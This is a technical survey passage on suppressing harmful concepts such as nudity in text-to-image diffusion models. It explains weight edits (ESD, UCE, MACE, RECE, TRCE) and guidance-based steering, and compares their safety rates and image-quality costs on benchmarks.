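# Suppressing harmful concepts in text-to-image models: safety gains and their cost in usefulness and image quality

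## How text-to-image models work and where a concept can be suppressed

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or a small set of them, that produces a picture to match a written description (the prompt). Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Z-Image are well-known examples whose weights anyone can download. Such models can depict a wide range of subjects because they are trained on enormous collections of captioned images from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first Stable Diffusion was trained on over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. The model's developers left in items that the creators of the collection had flagged as possibly inappropriate. A model trained on such data can also produce pornography, gore and demeaning caricature, sometimes for prompts that mention none of these.

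The question is whether a developer can stop a text-to-image model from drawing harmful things without making it worse at drawing anything else. Researchers usually frame this question in terms of concepts. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines a concept as any meaningful unit that a model can generate, such as an object like the Eiffel Tower, a painter's style, an abstract notion like freedom, or a sensitive category like nudity. The target concept is the one to suppress. The model should still be able to generate everything else, including neighbouring concepts, which are harmless but resemble the target. If an edit that removes horses also ruins the model's drawings of donkeys, that loss is collateral damage.

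### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. In Stable Diffusion this encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The program then generates a grid of random noise. The grid is much smaller than the final picture because the model works on compressed images, called latents, which greatly reduces the computation needed. A denoising network, called a U-Net for its U-shaped layout, estimates the noise in the latent. The program subtracts a little of that estimate and runs the network again on the result, typically for around 50 rounds. A decoder then expands the clean latent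 into pixels.

Training gives the denoiser a single task. The developers take a captioned image, compress it, add a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt vectors $c$. They adjust the weights $\theta$ to shrink the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

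This formula doesn't separate one concept from another. What the network learns about horses or bare skin is stored somewhere in its weights, unlabeled. Xie and colleagues note that suppression methods assume concepts are at least partly separate inside the model.

The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers. At each location in the latent image such a layer computes a query vector $Q$, and from each prompt token it computes a key $K$ and a value $V$. Its output, with $d$ for the length of the vectors, is

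$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location compares its query with every token's key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' values. *A-STAR* (2023) maps the attention for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and finds that attention to "cat" falls where the cat takes shape in the image and attention to "bird" falls on the bird. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has cross-attention layers at four resolutions (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023), and they act at every denoising step.

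This layout makes cross-attention an attractive place to suppress a concept. The matrices that produce its keys and values take only the prompt as input, so editing them changes what a word contributes and little else. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls these layers a "gateway to the prompt", but it also compares two similar generated pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was there, while self-attention, in which image locations exchange information, contributed car features both times. A concept can therefore still reach the picture through the network's general visual associations after an edit blocks the words for it. Blocking the words may be enough to suppress a named painter's style, but probably not nudity, which often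 appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it.

### Classifier-free guidance

A plain denoiser tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed what became the standard remedy, and many suppression methods are modifications of it. During training they blank out the conditioning at random (a class label in their experiments, the prompt in a text-to-image model), so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. Blanking 10 or 20 per cent of the time worked about equally well; 50 per cent was worse. During generation the network runs twice at every step, and the program combines the two predictions:

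$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ the prediction with it, and $s$ the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ the formula gives the prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the combined value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, with $s=1+w$, so different papers can report the same guidance strength as values one apart.

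Even without safety measures, stronger guidance improves the match to the prompt but reduces variety, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off using small images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. As the guidance scale rose from $w=0.1$ to $w=4$, the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises with confidence, increased from 66 to 260. FID, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones, worsened from 1.55 to 26.22. Comparisons between an edited model and its original should therefore use the same guidance scale for both, since a difference in quality may otherwise come from the guidance rather than the edit.

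The bracketed term in the formula is a direction from a generic picture towards whatever the prompt adds. Guidance can therefore suppress a concept: replacing the prompt with the target concept and reversing the sign gives a direction away from it. Users of Stable Diffusion do a rough version of this with negative prompts, which replace the prompt-free prediction with the prediction for something unwanted. Schramowski and colleagues add a third prediction, for a text that lists harmful subjects, and push each step away from it. Gandikota and colleagues use the reversed direction as a training target, so the change is stored in the model's weights.

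### Transformers and flow models

Newer models change both the network and the path from noise to image. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design of Stable Diffusion 3, which mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$, and a straight path in principle takes fewer steps to follow than a curved one. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, replaces the U-Net. It uses separate weights for text and image tokens but joins them in one attention operation, so the emerging image also alters the representation of the text. FLUX belongs to the same family, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) explains. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes Z-Image as a model of about 6 billion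 parameters that puts text and image tokens into a single sequence. The same weights process both, so there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. When Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, applied older weight edits directly to Z-Image, the model produced noise.

### What "responsible" covers

Papers in this field often state their goal as responsible generation, meaning output that is both safe and fair. *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam and Akhtar, 2025) lists age, gender and race under fairness, and harassment, sexual content and violence under safety.

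Safety is usually tested with Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of prompts published by Schramowski and colleagues. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. To build it, they searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords and phrases, and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, all written by real users. The search matched images by their similarity to the keyword, so a prompt could enter the set without containing any offensive word. They acknowledge that what counts as inappropriate varies with culture and audience, so a professional artist and a four-year-old, for example, need different settings.

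Fairness concerns who appears when the prompt leaves it open. Stable Diffusion's pictures for the prompt "doctor" lean heavily towards men. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, measure such imbalances with a deviation ratio. For $N$ images and $C$ groups, with $N_c$ images showing group $c$, it is

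$$\Delta=\max_c\frac{\left|N_c/N-1/C\right|}{1-1/C}$$

The score is 0 when the groups appear equally often and 1 when every image shows the same group. For "CEO", Stable Diffusion scored 0.92 on gender, meaning that an automatic classifier assigned the same gender to about 96 of every 100 images. The average over 36 professions was 0.68. Suppression is an odd tool for this problem, because the aim is to change the mix of genders rather than to remove, say, male doctors from the model. To change the mix, Li and colleagues add a "male" or a "female" signal to each image with equal probability.

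Safety and fairness are sometimes hard to separate. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and measured how many of the images were explicit nudes. The share was over 75 per cent for Japan, against an average of 35 per cent. The harm is partly the nudity itself and partly that the model depicts people of some nationalities this way more often than others.

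### Where developers can intervene

Developers can act at five points between the collection of training data and the delivery of a picture.

The earliest place to suppress a concept is the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on a filtered collection, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran the I2P prompts through the old and new models, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of a little under half. Users also complained about the quality of the new model's images. Exhaustive filtering remains difficult at the scale of the web, according to *VisualErase* (2026), and *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a filter depends heavily on the accuracy of its detector. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all harmful content from the training data, because their own method uses what the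 model has learned about such content to steer away from it. Still, when they applied their method to the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, the combination did better than either measure alone.

Prompt filters are the next option. An automatic rating service judged only 1.5 per cent of the I2P prompts to be toxic in their wording, yet Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images 39 per cent of the time across the whole set. A list of banned words would have let nearly all of these prompts through. Li and colleagues give the example of "a gorgeous woman", which can produce a nude without asking for one. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also describes prompt filters as brittle against rewording and jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get past a safeguard). *DSS* (2026) argues that the task is to keep the concept out of the generated image, which deleting a sensitive word from the prompt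 does not achieve.

A weight edit, often called concept erasure or unlearning, changes the model's stored parameters so that the target concept no longer appears. The edit can be made in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net, and Xie and colleagues see a trade-off in how deep it goes. Edits to the text encoder are lightweight and transfer easily to other models, but a paraphrase or an adversarial prompt may get around them. Edits deep in the U-Net suppress the concept more firmly but require more computing. All of these edits require far less computing than retraining. The edit by Gandikota and colleagues uses a short text description of the target, no images, and 1,000 small training steps.

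Steering changes the signals inside the network during generation and leaves the weights as they are. The method of Schramowski and colleagues acts on the noise predictions. Li and colleagues instead add a vector $c$, which represents a concept such as "anti-sexual", to the activations $h$ of the U-Net's narrowest layer. At each denoising step, $h$ becomes $h+\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. According to *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that whoever runs the model can switch the steering module off. This matters a great deal for a model that people download, but hardly at all for a service that accepts prompts and returns pictures, because its customers have no access to the module.

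Output filters act last, after the model has generated a picture. Stable Diffusion's first release included a safety checker, a classifier that withholds a finished picture if it looks unsafe. Because the code is public, users can remove the checker. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own image generator delivered pictures that the checker would have withheld. An output filter doesn't change the network, so the pictures it lets through are as good as they would be without it, but it also blocks some harmless pictures by mistake.

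Weight edits and steering attract most of the research, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons: retraining on curated data is expensive, and output filters are easy to bypass. Both methods also have the advantage of changing the picture instead of refusing to produce one. At medium strength, the steering method of Schramowski and colleagues put bikinis on people who would otherwise have been nude, and at higher strength it put them in dresses. The user still gets a picture, often close to the one the prompt described. But both methods interfere with the same process that generates everything else, so their effect on image quality needs to be measured.

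### The basic scores

A model that returned a grey square for every prompt would produce no harmful images, but it would also be useless. Papers therefore report at least one measure of how much of the target concept remains and others of how well the model still works.

The unsafe rate is the share of test prompts or images on which a detector finds the target concept. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Xie and colleagues call it the "erasure success rate", although a lower value means better erasure. To measure it for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for every I2P prompt and checked them with Q16, which flags a wide range of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, which they set to count only exposed genitalia. They counted an image as unsafe if either detector flagged it. This gave the overall rate of 39 per cent above, with rates ranging from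 34 per cent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 per cent for shocking images. Li and colleagues got 41 per cent using the same two detectors and five images per prompt. An unsafe rate depends on the detector and the set of prompts, so it means little unless both are specified.

To test how suppression affects harmless images, researchers usually use prompts from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions like "a brown dog catching a frisbee in a park". They commonly take 30,000 of these captions (COCO-30k), generate an image for each, and compute two scores.

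FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the generated pictures as a set with a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features. With means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$ for the real and the generated set,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

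A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means that a set of generated images is statistically closer to a set of real photographs. Schramowski and colleagues measured an FID of 14.43 for the unedited Stable Diffusion on COCO captions, so a value of 19 after an edit would mean that the images as a group had become less like real photographs.

The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. A higher score means a closer match, so a picture of a cat for a caption about a dog would lower it, even if the cat were well drawn. Li and colleagues report 31.33 for the unedited Stable Diffusion and 31.03 with their safety vector added. CLIP is a neural network that makes errors, and its scores do not always agree with human viewers' judgments. Some papers instead report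 a CLIP distance, where lower is better; Schramowski and colleagues give 0.75 for the unedited model.

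## Experiments with edits to the model's weights

Developers published the first weight edits for text-to-image models in 2023 and 2024, and most later edits reuse parts of three of these. ESD retrains part of the network for about ten minutes, UCE replaces the training with a formula, and MACE combines formulas with small trained add-ons. Newer edits score better, but the older ones are still the usual baselines. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its edit with ESD, UCE and UCE's successor RECE. Almost all of the experiments below edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, and many of them try to remove nudity.

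### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues start from a goal about probabilities. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the edited ones and $c$ the target concept. They want the edited model to produce an image $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

An image becomes rarer the more clearly it shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. A diffusion model never computes these probabilities. Its noise prediction does, however, correspond to the gradient of their logarithm, up to a scale factor, so Bayes' rule turns the goal into a rule about noise predictions:

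$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. In the earlier guidance example, the model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. The edited network at $\eta=1$ should predict 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for the target prompt. Ordinary guidance magnifies this change during image generation. If the prompt-free prediction stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 for the unedited model.

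Training needs two copies of the network, one frozen and one trainable. At each step, the trainable copy partly denoises a picture for the target prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program combines the two predictions into the target above and adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the squared error. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula for this loss.

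An edit's effects depend a good deal on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other painters' styles lost some of their features too. ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts that named Van Gogh. The researchers therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity.

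With ESD-u at $\eta=1$, the nudity detector's count on the I2P prompts fell from 796 to 134. FID on COCO captions went from 14.50 to 13.68, a slight improvement, possibly because COCO contains no nudity and an edited model that avoids nudity resembles it a little more. Stronger settings were less kind. They also had each model draw ten kinds of everyday object and checked with a classifier whether the objects were recognisable:

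| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last nine points of nudity removal cost nearly four times as much accuracy as the first 83.

Removing whole objects was less successful. Across ten edits, each aimed at one class of object, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent on the target class, but it also fell from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent on the nine other classes. The edit against French horns reduced accuracy on the other classes to 49.4 per cent. The edit against churches mainly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 per cent of the images.

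### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training. They edit only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, $W_k$ and $W_v$. Whoever makes the edit writes two lists. The list $E$ contains the text vectors $c_i$ to erase, each with a harmless replacement $c_i^*$, such as "art" for a painter's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The list $P$ contains the vectors $c_j$ to preserve. For either matrix, UCE looks for the $W$ that minimises

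$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum asks the new matrix to treat each erased vector as the old matrix treated its replacement. The second asks it to leave the preserved vectors alone. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=\left(\sum_{c_i\in E}W^{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

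The computation takes less than a minute and handles many concepts at once. The same formula can also change the mix of genders shown for a profession, for example by replacing "doctor" with "doctor" plus a suitable amount of "female".

In its developers' tests, UCE reduced the match between images and captions less than ESD did, but it also removed less nudity. After a nudity edit, the CLIP score on COCO captions was 31.26 for UCE and 30.45 for ESD-u, compared with 31.32 for the unedited model. UCE removed 49 per cent of the nudity and ESD-u removed 64 per cent. On the ten object classes, UCE was better than ESD at both erasing the target class and preserving the others. Accuracy on the target fell to 2.6 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 78.2 to 79.8 per cent, even though UCE was given no list of concepts to preserve.

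Gandikota and colleagues then erased some of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preservation list. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.09, up from 14.49 before erasure, and the CLIP score was 30.08. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell to 21.06. They suggest that a model needs some critical mass of artists to generate images at all.

### How an edit damages concepts that nobody listed

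An example with two dimensions shows where collateral damage can come from. Let the old matrix be the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. Call the target vector (1, 0) "horse" and send it to (0, 0). Put the neighbouring concept "donkey", at (0.8, 0.6), on the preservation list. UCE's formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

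Both constraints hold exactly. The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0), and it returns (0.8, 0.6) unchanged.

A third concept, say "rabbit", lies at (0, 1). It shares something with the donkey (perhaps long ears) but nothing with the horse, and nobody listed it. The new matrix sends it to about (1.33, 1). This moves the rabbit further than the horse moved, and in the horse's direction, so a prompt for a rabbit would now carry a strong horse signal.

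The donkey's first coordinate must still come out as 0.8, but the edit has blocked the horse direction, which used to supply it. It now has to come from the second coordinate, multiplied by 1.33 (0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8). The same factor applies to every other vector with a nonzero second coordinate. The distortion grows as the protected neighbour gets closer to the target. If the donkey were at (0.96, 0.28), the rabbit would land at about (3.43, 1).

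Leaving the donkey off the list would only move the damage. If the formula instead includes a mild penalty for any change to the matrix, the rabbit stays where it was, but the donkey collapses to about (0, 0.6). Real text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which leaves far more room to avoid such collisions, and practical versions of UCE add such a penalty. But a preservation list protects only the items on it and combinations of them, and nobody can list everything a model can draw.

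### MACE

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove as many as 100 concepts at once. They noticed that a text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the prompt. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. Editing only the word's own vector therefore misses part of the concept.

The first of MACE's three steps applies a formula much like UCE's to the words around the target concept. For a prompt about an airplane, it makes the keys and values of the other words match what they would have been if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane".

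In the second step, each target concept gets its own small module, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA is the product of two thin matrices, added to a large weight matrix, so there are few numbers to train. The unedited model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears. Training then reduces the attention between those regions and the target words. It concentrates on later denoising steps, when the layout is already in place. At earlier steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton could still become a portrait of any man, so an edit there might also damage the model's portraits of Bill Murray.

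The third step merges the modules using another closed-form solution, a single matrix that reproduces each module's output for its own concept. Averaging the modules instead makes them interfere with one another.

A test with 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities shows what the merging contributes. A celebrity detector scored the portraits:

| Version of the edit | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
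|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First step only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| Modules merged by averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Full MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% |

For nudity, Lu and colleagues counted 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's I2P images, compared with 111 after MACE, 123 after ESD-u and 182 after UCE. MACE had a better FID than the unedited model (13.42 against 14.04), but its CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.41, the lowest of any method they tested. Lu and colleagues consider this drop within a reasonable range.

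The test with 100 erased artists gives a better reason to distrust FID on everyday captions. ESD-x had an FID of 15.19, close to the original model's, but its CLIP score for 100 artists it was meant to retain fell from 28.90 to 21.21, almost as low as its score for the erased artists (20.89). MACE scored 28.58 on the retained artists.

### Edits that search for what they missed

A model can stop responding to the word "nudity" and still respond to other text vectors that carry the concept. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this with RECE. The method starts with UCE's edit, computes which text vector would still evoke the concept in the edited model, erases that vector too, and repeats the last two steps. For nudity, they ran three rounds, which took about three seconds in total.

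The number of nude body parts on I2P fell from 646 to 66, compared with 186 for UCE alone and 121 for ESD-u. The extra rounds worsened FID, measured here against the unedited model's own pictures, from 1.82 for UCE to 2.82, and lowered the CLIP score from 31.26 to 30.95. An early version with no limit on the extra vectors drew unrelated things poorly, so Gong and colleagues added a term that keeps those vectors small.

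AdvUnlearn applies a similar idea to ESD. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), it adds a penalty for changes on a set of retained concepts, and it was most robust when its developers edited the text encoder rather than the U-Net. STEREO first searches for prompts that still recover the concept, then edits the model against all of them. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) regard STEREO as the most robust of the existing edits, but they attribute much of the collateral damage in such systems to the editing stage, which still relies on older methods of changing the weights.

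### Four edits in one table

*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) compares these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both unsafe rates below are for nudity. The column for hard prompts gives the average rate over four prompt collections that researchers use to test robustness.

| Model | Unsafe rate, I2P | Unsafe rate, hard prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.8% | 87.05% | 16.71 | 31.3 |
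| ESD | 2.87% | 16.47% | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| UCE | 0.87% | 17.09% | 17.99 | 30.2 |
| RECE | 0.72% | 11.40% | 17.74 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.68% | 16.80 | 28.7 |

All four edits remove most of the nudity on ordinary user prompts, and the losses on harmless captions look small. On hard prompts, ESD, UCE and RECE still fail more than one time in ten, while MACE fails fewer than one time in fifty. MACE also has the best FID of the four, but its CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, is by far the worst, at 2.6 points below the unedited model.

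A greater loss of image quality doesn't always make a model safer, though. Two other fine-tuned edits in the same comparison, Selective Amnesia and Concept Ablation, have FIDs of 25.80 and 24.12, far worse than any in the table, and still fail on about 30 per cent of the hard prompts.

### Newer edits that aim for a better balance

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, build on the observation that the marker at the end of a prompt carries the meaning of the whole prompt. Their first stage applies a UCE-like formula to that marker's vector alone. A language model lists 20 synonyms for the target, and 15 sentence templates turn them into 300 unsafe prompts. The formula maps each unsafe prompt to a safe counterpart, such as one with "a person wearing clothes" in place of nudity. After this edit, 5.05 per cent of the I2P prompts tagged as sexual still produced unsafe images, compared with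 22.8 per cent when the keyword's vector was edited instead.

The second stage trains the layers that process the image, over only the first half of the denoising steps. It pushes the prediction towards the safe version of the prompt and away from the unsafe one, while an extra term keeps predictions made without a prompt from changing. Together, the two stages lowered the unsafe rate on the sexual prompts from 34.69 to 1.29 per cent, while the CLIP score fell only from 30.97 to 30.71. On the four hard prompt sets, the unsafe rate was between 0.70 and 2.00 per cent. In the same test, MACE had an unsafe rate of 7.09 per cent on the sexual prompts and a CLIP score of 28.84. TRCE did better on both measures, which looks like a real improvement in the trade-off.

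There is still a trade-off between safety and preservation. When Chen and colleagues lowered the weight on preservation, the unsafe rate fell to 0.64 per cent, but the CLIP score also fell, to 30.34, and FID against the unedited model's images worsened from 12.08 to 14.16.

TRCE's advantage was larger when the methods were used to remove all seven I2P categories at once. TRCE cut the overall unsafe rate from 35.6 to 2.0 per cent, with a CLIP score of 30.48. MACE reached 5.8 per cent, but its CLIP score fell to 21.66 and its FID rose to 56.33. This result would matter more than the nudity test to a developer who wants to suppress violence, hate and self-harm as well as nudity.

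Other teams have returned to the closed-form edit. *Empty SPACE* (2026) solves a version of UCE's problem that yields a sparse matrix, one with many zero entries. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues object that UCE only minimises the total error over both lists. With a long list, it may satisfy none of the constraints exactly, and they prove that protected concepts that overlap with the target can then change too.

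Their remedy makes preservation a strict condition. If the columns of $C$ are the protected vectors, the change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W C=0$, so the edit cannot affect any of them. Before that, the method projects the target onto a space of safe concepts and uses the result as its replacement. This keeps as much of the target as the safe concepts can express and makes the edit smaller.

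In the horse example, the strict condition alone changes nothing, because UCE had already preserved the donkey exactly. A gentler replacement partly helps. Sending the horse to its projection on the donkey, (0.64, 0.48), instead of to zero reduces the rabbit's movement from 1.33 to 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with ten object classes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a classifier that treats near-synonyms such as "cassette player" and "tape player" as one class:

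| Method | Accuracy on the erased class | Drop on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

The unedited model scored 85.9 per cent. Removing five painters' styles lowered the score on other styles by 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for UCE. The guarantee should have prevented any loss on protected classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss that remained to the text encoder, which mixes information about a word's position and neighbours into every vector, so the vector in an actual prompt never exactly matches the one on the list. The edit takes about seven seconds. Their experiments cover objects and styles but not nudity.

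Chatthee and colleagues limit the edit with two terms. A "push" term moves the target's new key or value away from its old one only until the two are sufficiently different. A "pull" term keeps the target close to a general category, such as "person" for Barack Obama, by requiring the edited vector to keep 40 per cent of its original similarity to that category. A fixed threshold would be too strict for "street performer", which may be only slightly similar to the category "professional", and too lax for "nurse", which is more similar.

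They also tested preservation more strictly than most. After erasing one celebrity, they checked 50 others who were not used in training the edit. For celebrities, artistic styles and trademarked characters or products, no rival method both erased more and preserved more. For nudity, the method only matched DUO, an earlier edit that trains on preferences.

### How far developers' own tests can be trusted

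All of these numbers come from people who had built a method and wanted to show that it worked, but some of the results agree closely across papers. Three teams ran ESD-u on the I2P prompts with the same nudity detector. Gandikota and colleagues reported a reduction of 83 per cent, and the counts by Gong and colleagues and Lu and colleagues give reductions of 81 and 83 per cent. The UCE paper reports a lower figure for ESD-u, 64 per cent, but a few minutes of fine-tuning almost certainly removes most nudity from Stable Diffusion's ordinary output.

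Exact rates and rankings are much less stable. ESD's unsafe rate on I2P is 2.87 per cent in Kim and Ghadiyaram's table and 31.15 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. The second team used only the sexual prompts and a sensitive detector setting, but these choices can't fully explain the gap, because the unedited model's rate only doubled, from 17.8 to 34.69 per cent. The choice of ESD variant may account for much of the rest. In Lu and colleagues' tests, ESD-x left 315 detections and ESD-u 123, with UCE in between, so whether UCE beats ESD at suppressing nudity depends on which variant is tested.

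Training settings vary too. The original recipe uses 1,000 training steps, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses 200 steps at ten times the learning rate. Such changes can be reasonable for a new experiment, but they mean the baseline is not quite the method its developers tested.

Measurements of damage depend even more on the set-up. UCE's FID against the unedited model's images is 1.82 in its own paper and 13.64 in the TRCE paper. The TRCE paper used 3,000 images, while COCO tests usually use 30,000, and FID tends to be higher on small samples.

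The list of concepts to preserve can matter more than the editing method. With 100 artists erased, UCE had an FID of 15.09 in its developers' tests and 77.72 in tests by Lu and colleagues. The developers protected the 900 remaining artists on their list, while Lu and colleagues used a retention group of 100, which most likely explains the gap. Both results are probably correct, so a company that wants to remove 100 artists would need to know which setup its own resembles.

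Developers also decide which harmless concepts to check. COCO captions describe things like dogs, kitchens and buses, so testing with them reveals little about how an edit affects concepts closely related to the removed one. These tests can also miss cases where the model still draws each object but no longer combines them correctly. Measuring the unsafe rate straight after an edit doesn't show whether the concept will return when someone trains the model further.

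Researchers with competing methods tend to run tests that show a method's weaknesses. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reproduces results from an earlier comparison in which researchers used MACE to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy, then measured how far the model's pictures of other subjects had drifted. The FID was 118 for Mickey Mouse and 112 for SpongeBob. Even for legislators, who have very little in common with Snoopy, it was 66.

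## Experiments with steering during generation

Editing a model's weights affects every picture it generates, including harmless ones. Steering lets an operator set the strength for each request, and developers often present this as a way to avoid collateral damage. But steering can also spoil harmless pictures if it runs on every prompt, so the outcome depends heavily on what triggers the steering and how strong it is. The experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4 unless another model is named.

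### A safety term in the guidance formula

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, extends classifier-free guidance with a prediction for a text $S$ that lists 20 harms, from "hate" to "cruelty". With $c$ for the user's prompt, the combined prediction is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\right],\qquad \gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

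Without $\gamma$ this is ordinary guidance. The factor $\mu$ decides, separately for each number in the latent, whether the safety term acts:

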